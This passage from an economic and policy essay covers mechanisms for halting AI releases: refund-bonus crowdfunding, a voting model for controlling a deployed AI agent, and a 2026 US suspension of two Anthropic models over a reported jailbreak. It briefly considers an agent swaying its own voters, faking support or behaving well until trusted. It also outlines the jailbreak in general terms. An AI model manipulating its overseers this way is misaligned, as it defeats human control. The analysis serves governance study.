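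The sponsor could exploit this by charging each hospital just under $3 million and keeping almost $2 billion. Tabarrok expected competition among sponsors to push the charge down towards an equal share of the cost. A public body could also offer the contract at cost.

If all 1,000 hospitals must accept, a single lost reply would stop the purchase, just as it would when a developer insists on unanimity. It would also cost the foundation almost $10 million in bonuses. The foundation could instead require only 800 acceptances at $1.25 million each. In the stable outcomes, exactly 800 hospitals then accept and the purchase succeeds, but every hospital would rather be one of the 200 that don't pay, and the contract doesn't determine which hospitals those are.

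Tabarrok also examined what happens when each person's value is private. With values spread evenly between zero and a maximum, and ignoring the cost of the project, the sponsor earns most by setting terms that about half the people accept and requiring about half to accept. The project then goes ahead about half the time. His formula for the sponsor's average income, after bonuses but before the cost of the project, is

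*V*\* × *K* × (chance that exactly *K* people accept),

where *V*\* is the lowest value at which someone accepts and *K* is the number of acceptances required. For 1,000 hospitals with losses between zero and $6 million, the maximum is about $3 million × 500 × 2.5 per cent, or $38 million. A sponsor that must pay the developer $1 billion for each success could therefore succeed at most 3.8 per cent of the time without losing money. If there were 100,000 hospitals and the price were still $1 million per hospital, the limit would be about 0.4 per cent. Bonuses can overcome pessimism, but they don't remove the obstacle that Mailath and Postlewaite identified.

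Tabarrok noted an important exception, which applies when the sponsor can deny the benefit to anyone who refuses to pay. Accepting is then the best choice however many acceptances the contract requires. Stopping a release protects every hospital, including those that paid nothing. A sponsor could instead offer help with repairs during a 90-day delay only to hospitals that contributed, but that would leave patients at other hospitals exposed.

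Zubrickas (2014), in *The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses*, made the bonus proportional to the pledge. The sponsor sets aside a pot *B*. If the total pledged, *X*, is less than the target, someone who pledged *x* gets the pledge back plus

(*x*/*X*)*B*.

Suppose *B* is $20 million and pledges stall at $900 million. A hospital that pledged $1 million would receive a bonus of about $22,000, and it could almost double this by pledging $2 million. Other pledgers have the same incentive, so competition for bonuses pushes the total up to the target.

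The pot should not exceed the net value of the project (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017, *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*), which here is $3 billion minus $1 billion, or $2 billion. With a larger pot, if pledges were just short of the target, the hospitals would together receive more from failure than from success, so at least one would prefer to let the fund fail.

### Students with two minutes to pledge

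Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, tested these bonuses on undergraduates at Purdue University. Groups of ten had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. Each student privately learned what the project was worth to them, between 20 and 100 experimental dollars, and received that amount if the group reached the target, whether or not they had contributed. Everyone could see the pledges as they came in. The researchers paid students one US dollar for every 50 experimental dollars they earned.

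| Bonus if the campaign failed | Campaigns that reached the target | Average shortfall in failed campaigns | Average bonuses per campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 of 170 (43.5%) | 86.2 | 0 |
| 20% of all pledges | 133 of 220 (60.5%) | 29.0 | 21.43 |
| 20% of pledges in the first minute | 154 of 230 (67.0%) | 49.8 | 12.79 |

Both bonuses raised the success rate by more than chance would explain. The difference between their effects could have been due to chance, but the early bonus cost much less.

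Timing explains much of the pattern. Without a bonus, campaigns that started slowly tended to fail, because students who saw little cooperation in the first minute were less likely to contribute in the second. When the bonus covered all pledges, many students waited until the last few seconds, and some groups then misjudged the total they needed. *Civic Crowdfunding for Agents with Negative Valuations and Agents with Asymmetric Beliefs* (2019) explains that if the bonus is the same whenever people pledge, they have no reason to pledge before the deadline, so they wait to see whether others will pay. An organizer with only 23 days to raise money for an AI buyout could limit the bonus to pledges made in the first 11.

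A sponsor would have to risk the bonus money. In the experiment's failed campaigns, students pledged an average of about 90 per cent of the target when every pledge earned a bonus. When only pledges in the first minute earned one, those early pledges averaged about 66 per cent of the target. At those rates, a failed attempt to raise $1 billion would cost the sponsor about $180 million if every pledge earned a bonus and $130 million if only early pledges did. A 10 per cent early bonus would cost less, but only 44 of the 90 campaigns that offered it in the experiment succeeded.

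The experiment is good evidence that bonuses help small groups coordinate. It is weaker evidence about 1,000 hospitals, although Cason and colleagues cited an earlier study that found groups of ten can find cooperation as hard as groups of 40 or 100. The chance of success fell by almost one percentage point with each round, as students increasingly waited until the end. Every project was worth at least 469 experimental dollars to its group, well above the target, so the results do not show whether bonuses would also help fund purchases that are not worth their cost. Cason and colleagues called for tests with such projects and for field experiments.

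Bonuses may also help when several developers must agree to the same pause. Each could hold out for a larger payment, like the owners whose land was needed for Calabresi and Melamed's park. In Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026), Tabarrok reported that he and the same two colleagues had run a new experiment offering refund bonuses to owners who agreed to sell, and that the bonuses reduced the holdout problem.

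### Separate funds for supporters and objectors

A fund that only objectors can join leaves out the people who want the release, so it can stop a release that should have gone ahead.

*Civic Crowdfunding for Agents with Negative Valuations and Agents with Asymmetric Beliefs* addresses this for public projects by running two funds, one for people who want the project and one for people who don't. The project goes ahead if support is at least as large as opposition. If the expected harm in the original hospital case were lowered to $120 million, the software firms could pledge $100 million and the developer $40 million, which together would exceed the hospitals' pledges.

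The comparison works only if both sides contribute in proportion to what they stand to lose. Software firms can free ride on each other just as hospitals can. If five large hospital groups face 10,000 small software firms, the hospitals may win because they can organize more easily, even when the firms have more at stake.

### How *Resourced Authority* works

Praphul Chandra, Sujit Gujar and Ganesh Ghalme combined these ideas in *Resourced Authority*, a formal model for controlling an AI agent that is already in use. In the model, voters decide in each period whether the agent may run and how much computing power it gets.

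1. **Identity.** An outside system verifies that each voter is a distinct human being with a stake in the decision. Neither the agent nor the company deploying it can vote.
2. **Contributions.** People who want the agent to run pay into an authorize fund, and people who want it stopped pay into a halt fund. Early contributors earn a larger bonus if the agent does not run.
3. **Scores.** For each fund, the mechanism adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the result.
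4. **Thresholds.** The authorize score must reach a minimum and must also exceed the halt score by a set margin. An agent needs a larger margin to start than to continue.
5. **Safety ceiling.** Outside evaluators certify whether the agent is safe to run and the most computing power it may use. No amount of money can raise that limit.
6. **Licence.** If the agent passes, the mechanism issues a signed hardware licence with a metered computing budget and an expiry date. A larger lead gives the agent a larger budget, up to the safety ceiling.

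The two margins keep the agent from switching on and off whenever support shifts slightly. Suppose the authorize score must exceed the halt score by at least 50 for the agent to start, and by at least 20 for it to continue. With an authorize score of 100 and a halt score of 36, the lead is 64 and the agent can start. If the halt score later rises to 70, the lead falls to 30, which is too small to start but enough to keep running. If the halt score reaches 81, the lead is only 19 and the agent must stop.

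The square-root rule comes from quadratic funding, a method that Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed for paying for public goods. In *Resourced Authority*'s own example, five supporters contribute 4 each and one objector contributes 36. The scores are

(5 × √4)² = 10² = 100 for the supporters, and

(√36)² = 36 for the objector.

The objector has paid more than all the supporters together, 36 against 20, but loses because the formula rewards broad support.

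If nine objectors contribute 4 each instead, the total is still 36, but their score is (9 × √4)² = 324, and the agent stops. The formula gives the same score to nine real people and to one person with nine accounts. Splitting a sum equally among *n* accounts multiplies its score by *n*, so the single objector would need only three accounts to score 108 and overtake the supporters. The supporters could cheat in the same way, so the result would depend on who could create more false identities. Identity checks prevent this, but they would not stop a rich objector from giving eight real people 4 each to contribute. The model relies on an outside system to prevent both false identities and collusion.

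In ordinary quadratic funding, the score is a sum of money. The five supporters give $20 in total, and a matching fund adds $80 to make $100. This discourages free riding because each contributor's next dollar raises the total by about $5. In a buyout, however, the matching fund could have to supply nearly all the money. If 1,000 hospitals gave $1,000 each, the formula would produce $1 billion, but only $1 million would come from the hospitals and the other $999 million would have to come from the matching fund.

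*Resourced Authority* has no matching fund of this kind. It uses the score only to make the decision and set the computing budget.

### What the model proves and what it assumes

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme prove that people who would be harmed never gain by contributing to the authorize fund. The matching result for supporters also requires that the contribution plus the possible bonus be no more than the agent is worth to them, because with a larger bonus a supporter might prefer the agent to fail. They also prove that contributing early is at least as good as waiting, if others do not change their contributions in response.

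Their main theorem is that the agent runs exactly when the support of everyone it benefits, measured by what the agent is worth to them, passes the thresholds against the opposition of everyone it harms. But the theorem assumes, following earlier work, that each person is willing to contribute up to that full value, less any bonus. It also assumes that everyone's values are common knowledge, and it covers only outcomes that no group of objectors could overturn by acting together. These conditions assume away most of the free-rider problem. The paper does not analyze the case of private values, in which Mailath and Postlewaite found that large groups fail.

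One step of the proof also seems to conflict with the payment rules. It assumes that objectors who lose the vote are no worse off for having contributed, based on a refund rule in the earlier work. But under the model's own rules, if the agent runs, the money in both funds pays for its computing power and oversight, so the objector who gave 36 would lose all of it. An objector who expected to lose would do better to contribute almost nothing, and if many did so, the halt score would understate the opposition.

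The developer posts a bond, and if an independent process later confirms that the agent caused harm, the bond goes to the objectors who suffered it. Someone who was harmed but never contributed to the halt fund receives nothing. Hardware can record which model ran and how much computing power it used, but people still have to judge whether it did harm. *Resourced Authority* therefore suits cases where the outcome is easy to check, such as whether an electricity grid stayed up.

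The model excludes catastrophic and irreversible harm, which it leaves to the safety ceiling. It also rates general-purpose chatbots as a poor fit, because they have no clear community of voters, could cause a catastrophe, and do harm that does not depend on how much computing power they use. The hospital case falls outside the model for similar reasons. An AI model that finds security flaws could affect hospitals anywhere, and a single successful attack may need little computing power. Better candidates include an agent that runs a city's services or manages shared scientific equipment.

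The hardest unsolved problem is that the agent, unlike a bridge or other ordinary public project, may influence the people who vote on it. It could persuade them directly, create a false impression of public support, or behave well until it had earned their trust. *Resourced Authority* limits the damage by basing compensation on confirmed outcomes instead of opinion, and by defining a halt as a pause followed by a review. It doesn't prove that the vote would still reflect what people wanted before the agent influenced them.

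The model also does not pay a developer whose agent is stopped. The contributors get their money back with any early bonus, and the developer loses its profit *v*. In return for taking part, the developer has its liability capped at the bond while the agent runs within the approved limits, but the cap is worth something only if the developer would otherwise face serious claims. The voters use money to express how strongly they feel, but none of it buys out the developer, so the mechanism is an override rather than a buyout right.

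## Overrides that pay the developer nothing

The holder of an override can stop a release without raising money, even if *R* is zero. But it also doesn't have to pay the developer, and having to pay is what makes a buyer weigh the developer's loss against the harm. The holder bears none of *v* or *b*, so much depends on what evidence it needs, who can overrule it, and what it stands to gain or lose. The best evidence comes from June 2026, when the US government caused Anthropic to withdraw two models for 18 days.

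### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), he required the company to obtain a licence before transferring either model to any other country or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. It had 90 minutes to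 do so, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*.

Lutnick cited laws on technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence, but he did not describe the danger. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Axios reported that Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was already following Mythos because large banks planned to use it.

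The two sides gave different accounts of what followed. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described the jailbreak as making a cyberweapon usable. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes his account, in which officials first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. According to Anthropic, the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and repair its flaws, and the flaws it found were minor and already known.

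Anthropic later tested the claim that Fable 5 had revealed something new, and reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one flaw, and all eight of the other models Anthropic tried could do the same. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 prevented little harm, because an attacker could have used another model. But Anthropic chose and reported these tests itself, while it was trying to get its product back on sale. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a possible further motive, a fear that a China-linked group might reach Mythos through the jailbreak, but its sources for this are anonymous.

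On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations without a licence. On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models, and public access resumed the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said that it blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also refuses harmless programming requests more often. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

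In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and help develop standards for future models. It also offered the government earlier access to new models, staff to help with testing and significant computing power. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reported that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. So an official who isn't allowed to sell a veto for cash can still trade it for something valuable. Some of these concessions may have made the models safer, but a veto holder who can ask for computing power has a reason to object more often.

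### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, but had never used one to bar every foreigner from a product.

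The legal difficulty is that people who use a model through the internet receive only its answers, while its weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released" to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that an answer to a prompt is probably not a release. The Commerce Department had said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not enough to count as a release, and it had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

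Commerce could reply that distillation lets users copy a model's abilities. The Harvard essay compares this with selling software in machine-readable form. A skilled buyer can sometimes reconstruct the source code, yet the rules do not treat handing over the machine-readable version as a release. Rozenshtein considered another theory, that some answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to build cyberweapons. That theory would support restricting dangerous answers better than it would support banning the whole model, which would also block harmless uses such as help with spreadsheets.

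Rozenshtein still found the government's case plausible on its face. But he pointed out that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many legislators thought existing law did not cover it. The regulation Lutnick cited was also narrower than his order, since it concerns military intelligence in listed countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela.

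Some members of Congress also questioned the procedure in a *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), published by Representative Liccardo's office. They asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the statute requires before officials identify an emerging technology for control. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required.

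A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23, a week before Commerce withdrew it. The export control statute is a further obstacle to such suits, because it exempts these decisions from most of the ordinary rules for challenging federal agencies in court. Anthropic complied and negotiated instead of suing. A quick settlement may be worth more than even a strong legal argument to a developer losing sales every day.

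### What the suspension cost

Anthropic's revenue in May was running at more than $47 billion a year. Eighteen days of that is

$47 billion × 18/365 = $2.3 billion.

This is a rough ceiling on the revenue lost during the suspension. The true figure was probably much lower, because Anthropic's other models stayed on sale. If the two new models would have brought in a fifth of the company's revenue and half of that business moved to its older models, the loss would be about $230 million in revenue. The loss in profit would be smaller, since Anthropic could use the idle chips for something else. Neither figure includes revenue lost from customers who left for good.

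The harm to users is harder to estimate. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that businesses might find the models built into their sales platforms and programming tools, and that suddenly losing them could interrupt work. Most of these businesses had had only three days to start relying on Fable 5, so a similar order a year after launch would do far more damage.

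Under a buyout right, the government would have had to pay Anthropic roughly that $230 million before stopping the models. It would have had more reason to check Amazon's findings first, and perhaps to ask Anthropic to repair one safeguard rather than shut the models down worldwide. It would also have spent public money compensating a company whose product might have been dangerous.

### The restricted launch of GPT-5.6

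The White House treated OpenAI more gently. It asked the company to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. OpenAI agreed and launched the model to a short list of them on June 26, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Mythos 5 partly returned the same day.

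Restricting a model before launch interrupts nobody's work, and it lets some defenders use the model straight away. But a request gives the developer even less protection than an order. OpenAI had no formal decision to challenge and no published rule for who counted as a trusted partner. It could legally have refused, but two weeks earlier the government had shown what it could do to a developer that, in Sacks's account, had turned down a request. OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

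### Advice and the power to stop

An adviser can delay or embarrass a developer but cannot stop a release. This is easy to overlook when the adviser's assessment is compulsory. One proposed US framework would require CAISI to evaluate advanced models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes of this proposal that CAISI could not block a model, and that the developer could release it if CAISI missed a deadline. If CAISI had too few staff to meet its deadlines, the requirement would do little more than delay releases.

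The holders below differ widely in what they can do.

| Holder | Power over a release | Trigger | Evidence | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US Commerce Department** | Can require a licence at once | A national security concern about an export | No published test | Courts, within narrow limits |
| **European Commission** | Can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines | A breach of the AI Act or a serious systemic risk | Company documents and its own evaluations | EU courts |
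| **California** | None; can seek fines | Missing or false safety disclosures | Published safety plans and incident reports | State courts |
| **Anthropic's trust** | Indirect, through the directors it elects | None set for a single release | What the directors obtain from managers | Shareholders may sue the trustees |
| **OpenAI's safety committee** | Can halt a release | Its own judgement of the risk | The company's safety findings | None for outsiders |
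| **Embedded evaluators** | None, unless a contract grants it | Whatever they agree with the developer | Direct access to models and staff | The developer may reject the advice |

Of these, only the Commerce Department is known to have caused a developer to take a major model off the market.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. A developer that ignores the Commission's request to withdraw a model risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with revenue of $47 billion, the maximum fine would be about $1.4 billion. A developer that expected to earn more than that from the model might decide to pay, so the Commission's power is somewhere between a veto and a fee for disobeying.

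California's law makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, told Axios that the laws in California, New York and Illinois were a good first step, and that she would add outside audits and legal liability. She also proposed examining each company's most capable models every quarter. Testers are under pressure to finish quickly when a launch depends on their tests, and a developer can misuse or lose control of a model it never releases. Regular inspections would also give a regulator more than 90 minutes' worth of evidence if it later had to act.

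Formal powers inside AI companies may be weaker in practice than they look. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was due to gain the right to elect three of the company's five directors by 2025, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. They can replace directors who take too many risks, but that is a slow way to stop an imminent release. If the trustees are too lax, only the company and its larger shareholders can sue them, and shareholders have little reason to object to a profitable release.

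The directors have wide discretion to release or withhold a model. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its board must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of the people its conduct affects. Courts rarely second-guess that balance if the directors act carefully and have no conflict of interest. The board could therefore withhold a dangerous model with little fear of its shareholders. If it released the model instead, it would also have little to fear from the hospitals, which have no right to sue over the company's purpose.

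OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a more direct power. Under the company's 2025 commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release. Its members still need the company to function after they use that power. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him days later, after employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Most of the directors who had voted to remove him then lost their seats. That dispute was about a person rather than a model, but a committee that blocked a valuable release could face the same threat. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* emphasizes that employees and suppliers with a share in future profits may push a company towards profit harder than its ordinary shareholders.

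Embedded evaluators have good information but no say in whether a model is released. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could see problems months before launch. Their findings could lead to an override only if their contract let them block a release themselves or report to a regulator that can.

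### What a statutory process would add

Two days before the June order, Amodei called for the government to have legal power to block dangerous models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. He proposed that the power rely on testing by qualified third parties and include protection against political favouritism. After the order, Anthropic repeated that it supported such a power if it rested on a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic has an interest in compulsory testing, because a large developer can afford it more easily than a small rival can. But it had stated its position publicly before the government used any such power against it.

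The most useful thing a statute could add is a test for when to act. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have begun drafting one for jailbreaks. It would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily attackers could find it. By Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would score close to zero on the first measure, but it would score high if Sacks was right that it made a cyberweapon usable. An independent laboratory could have compared Fable 5 with older models and settled much of that disagreement before anyone shut the model down.

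An emergency may not leave time for a test. A statute could let officials suspend a model immediately for, say, seven days, and require an independent finding to extend the suspension. Under such a statute, the government would have had to produce its evidence by June 19 or let the models return.

### One approval or several

A law must also specify how many people have to agree. In June, one department acted without review by others. Suppose instead that a release needs approval from a three-person panel. Each reviewer has a 90 per cent chance of approving a safe model and a 20 per cent chance of approving a harmful one, and their mistakes are independent.

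If all three must approve, a harmful model gets through only when all three are wrong, which has a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. But the panel also stops 27.1 per cent of safe models, because the probability that all three correctly approve a safe model is 0.9³, or 72.9 per cent. If one approval is enough, the panel lets through more harmful models and stops fewer safe ones.

The last two columns of the table show the total loss from both kinds of mistake if these rates apply to 100 releases, ten of them harmful. As in the hospital case, every release is worth $140 million to the developer and its users. Each harmful release does $200 million of expected harm in the first of these columns and $10 billion in the second.

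| Approvals needed | Safe releases stopped | Harmful releases allowed | Loss at $200 million of harm | Loss at $10 billion of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0.1% | 48.8% | $305 million | $48.1 billion |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 10.4% | $415 million | $10.6 billion |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.8% | $3.4 billion | $4.2 billion |

With the smaller harm, requiring only one approval works best, because most releases are safe and stopping them loses a lot of value. With the larger harm, it is worth stopping a quarter of the safe releases to catch nearly all the harmful ones. A sensible law might therefore require one approval for ordinary models and unanimous approval for models that could cause a catastrophe.

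These figures depend heavily on the reviewers making their mistakes independently. If all three rely on the same test results from the developer, they will tend to make the same mistakes. If their mistakes were identical, every rule would stop 10 per cent of safe models and allow 20 per cent of harmful ones, and two of the three reviewers would add nothing. A panel gains more from running its own tests than from adding members who read the same report.

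The effect of a voting rule also depends on whether the panel is approving restrictions or releases. Aarne and Petrie studied voting rules for states that jointly control the software on AI chips, where the states would mostly be approving new restrictions. Requiring unanimity for a restriction lets the state most willing to take risks set the limit, whereas requiring it for a release gives that power to the most cautious member. More generally, when *k* of *n* members must approve, *n* − *k* + 1 refusals are enough to block. A panel that needs four approvals out of five can therefore approve a proposal despite one refusal, but not two.

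A member whose approval is essential can also demand favours for it. Aarne and Petrie worried about this in a scheme where chips would stop working unless every state signed the next update. They suggested letting a majority extend the existing rules while the argument continued. The equivalent for AI would keep a model running under its current restrictions while the panel disagreed about changing them, and require unanimity only for first releases. The emergency power would need to be separate, or a majority could keep a model running after it had proved dangerous.

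### When the government might have to pay

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. Judging by how the Supreme Court has treated other property, a ban on releasing a model usually would not require compensation. If it did, the override would become a buyout at a price set by a court.

In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), a brewer lost most of the value of his brewery when Kansas banned alcohol, and the Court held that the state owed him nothing. *Miller v. Schoene* (1928) is closer to the hospital case. Virginia ordered landowners to cut down red cedars that carried a disease harmful to nearby apple orchards. The trees were healthy enough to keep and their owners had done nothing wrong, but the Court allowed the state to save the more valuable crop without paying for the cedars. A government that stopped a model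 to protect hospitals could make a similar argument.

Outside the clearest cases, courts use a test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). They look at how much the owner lost, whether the rule upset expectations the owner had reasonably relied on when investing, and what kind of action the government took. A developer challenging a short suspension would probably lose under this test. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building was not automatically a taking, and Anthropic's models were unavailable for less than three weeks.

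A permanent ban would give the developer a stronger claim, though perhaps still a weak one. *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) requires compensation when a rule destroys all the value of a piece of land, unless existing law already forbade the use. But the Court added that owners of other kinds of property should expect that new rules might make their property worthless. AI developers would struggle to argue that they didn't expect regulation, because they have been asking for it.

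The government would be much more likely to owe the developer payment if it seized the model's weights, or passed them to another company, than if it forbade the developer to release them. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court required payment when officials took part of a farmer's raisin crop, even though the aim was to regulate the market. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Court recognized trade secrets as property and held that the government may owe compensation if it discloses secrets it had promised to protect.

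A legislature can choose to compensate developers even when the Constitution does not require it. Compensation would spread the cost of stopping a release across taxpayers and could make developers more willing to report dangers in their own models. But guaranteed compensation, like appraised prices, could encourage developers to build models the government is likely to stop.

### A veto holder that owns shares

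Press reports have described a proposal to give the US government a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI. If it went ahead, a government with power over releases would also share in one developer's profits, which would give it a financial reason to allow that developer's releases and obstruct those of its competitors.

The effect on a single OpenAI release could be small. In the hospital case, the profit *v* is $40 million, so a 5 per cent share is worth $2 million. If the correct threshold for stopping the release is $140 million of harm, a government that also counted its own return would raise it to $142 million. The government already collects more than $2 million in tax on that profit, since the federal rate on corporate profits is 21 per cent.

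Unlike a stake in OpenAI, a tax also applies to its rivals. Suppose a rival wants to release a similar model, which would cost OpenAI $400 million in profit, partly by forcing it to cut prices. The government's stake would lose $20 million. If the government counted that loss, it would block the release at $120 million of expected harm, although the release is worth allowing until expected harm reaches $140 million. Much of OpenAI's $400 million loss is not a cost to society, because it goes to customers through lower prices.

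Share prices could put more pressure on officials than the profit from any one model. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, the government's stake would be worth $50 billion. If a suspension then lowered the company's value by 10 per cent, it would cost the government $5 billion on paper, just as officials had to decide whether the model was safe.

The government could reduce the conflict by placing the shares in an independent fund and giving the veto to an agency whose budget does not depend on them. It could also hold equal stakes in all the large developers, which would remove the reason to favour OpenAI but make officials more reluctant to restrain the industry as a whole. Neither would remove suspicion entirely, since there were grounds to suspect the June order even without a stake. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with abilities similar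 to Fable 5's, and that the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic. If the government had also owned part of Anthropic's largest competitor, it would have had a much harder time showing that the order was about safety.

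## How developers, rivals and speculators can game the right

A government that owns shares in a developer could misuse a veto for profit. A buyout right would tempt more people because it involves a payment. A developer may create or exaggerate a danger to collect the payment, and a rival may pay to remove a competing product. A speculator with no stake in the release may buy the right to resell it. The closest evidence comes from carbon credits, drug companies and bargaining experiments.

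### Building a model to be paid for withholding it

Suppose a model would cost $30 million to build and earn $10 million if released. No developer would build it for its customers. But suppose the set price is $60 million, and write *q* for the chance that someone pays it. Building the model is then profitable if

60*q* + 10(1 − *q*) > 30,

which is true whenever *q* is above 40 per cent. If the price were $10 million, the same as the profit *v*, the developer would earn $10 million either way and would not build the model. The temptation therefore comes from any part of the price above *v*, including a markup meant to reflect the benefit to users.

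Chemical plants faced a similar temptation when they could earn carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas and a waste product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, plants in developing countries could sell these credits to polluters in richer ones. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) reports that each tonne destroyed earned 11,700 credits. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* put the cost of destruction at less than €1 per credit, while credits sold for more than €24 at their peak in 2008. Even at €10 a credit, a plant that produced 3 tonnes of HFC-23 per 100 tonnes of refrigerant would earn about €3,500 in credits per tonne of refrigerant, more than twice the refrigerant's price.

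A plant could earn more credits by making refrigerant that nobody needed, or by running its process less efficiently so that each tonne produced more of the waste gas HFC-23. The scheme's regulators tried to limit both by admitting only existing plants and by capping the HFC-23 that a plant could claim at 3 tonnes per 100 tonnes of refrigerant. The participating plants reported an average of 2.99 tonnes, although one large American plant had reduced its figure to 1.37. That average alone does not prove that any plant produced extra HFC-23 on purpose. Stronger evidence comes from *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011), which found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 during periods when they could not claim credits for it.

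The clearest case comes from Russia, under a parallel scheme for industrialized countries called Joint Implementation. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reported on a study by Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss of Russian plants that destroyed HFC-23 and another greenhouse gas, SF6. Before it could earn credits, one plant produced 2 tonnes of waste SF6 for every 100 tonnes of useful SF6. Between 2008 and 2010, when it could earn them, it produced 16.9 tonnes. Schneider estimated that the Russian plants received between 28 million and 33 million extra credits. Yeo (2015), in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*, reported that three of the four factories studied had lost their safeguards against producing extra waste for credits, and that the fourth never had any.

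The evidence on the scheme for developing countries is more mixed. Munnings and colleagues examined 12 projects in China and Mexico, where some plants received credits for cuts that never happened, but cautious limits on claims also left some real cuts without credits. They estimated that the two errors nearly cancelled out, so the projects had little net effect on emissions. That estimate depends on what the plants would have emitted without the scheme, which nobody could observe. It also does not show that the buyers paid a sensible price. In Meng's *Struggle over “super” greenhouse gas*, the campaigner Clare Perry valued China's HFC-23 credits at more than €1.6 billion, even at a record low price. The estimated cost of destroying the gas was €43.5 million.

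An AI developer could imitate the Russian plant by training a model further on attack techniques that few customers want. A similar warning sign would be a model that became more dangerous but no more useful. A developer could also exaggerate the danger by publishing alarming test results that independent testers cannot reproduce. Independent tests would help expose exaggeration, but they take time and would not help if the developer had really made the model more dangerous.

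The better defence is to pay the developer no more than *v*, calculated from ordinary sales. Schneider proposed a similar rule for HFC-23, a strict benchmark that would base credits on a low level of waste instead of each plant's own record. Here, *v* would exclude profits from dangerous abilities the developer could have left out. But an honest developer would lose money if it could not make its useful product safer.

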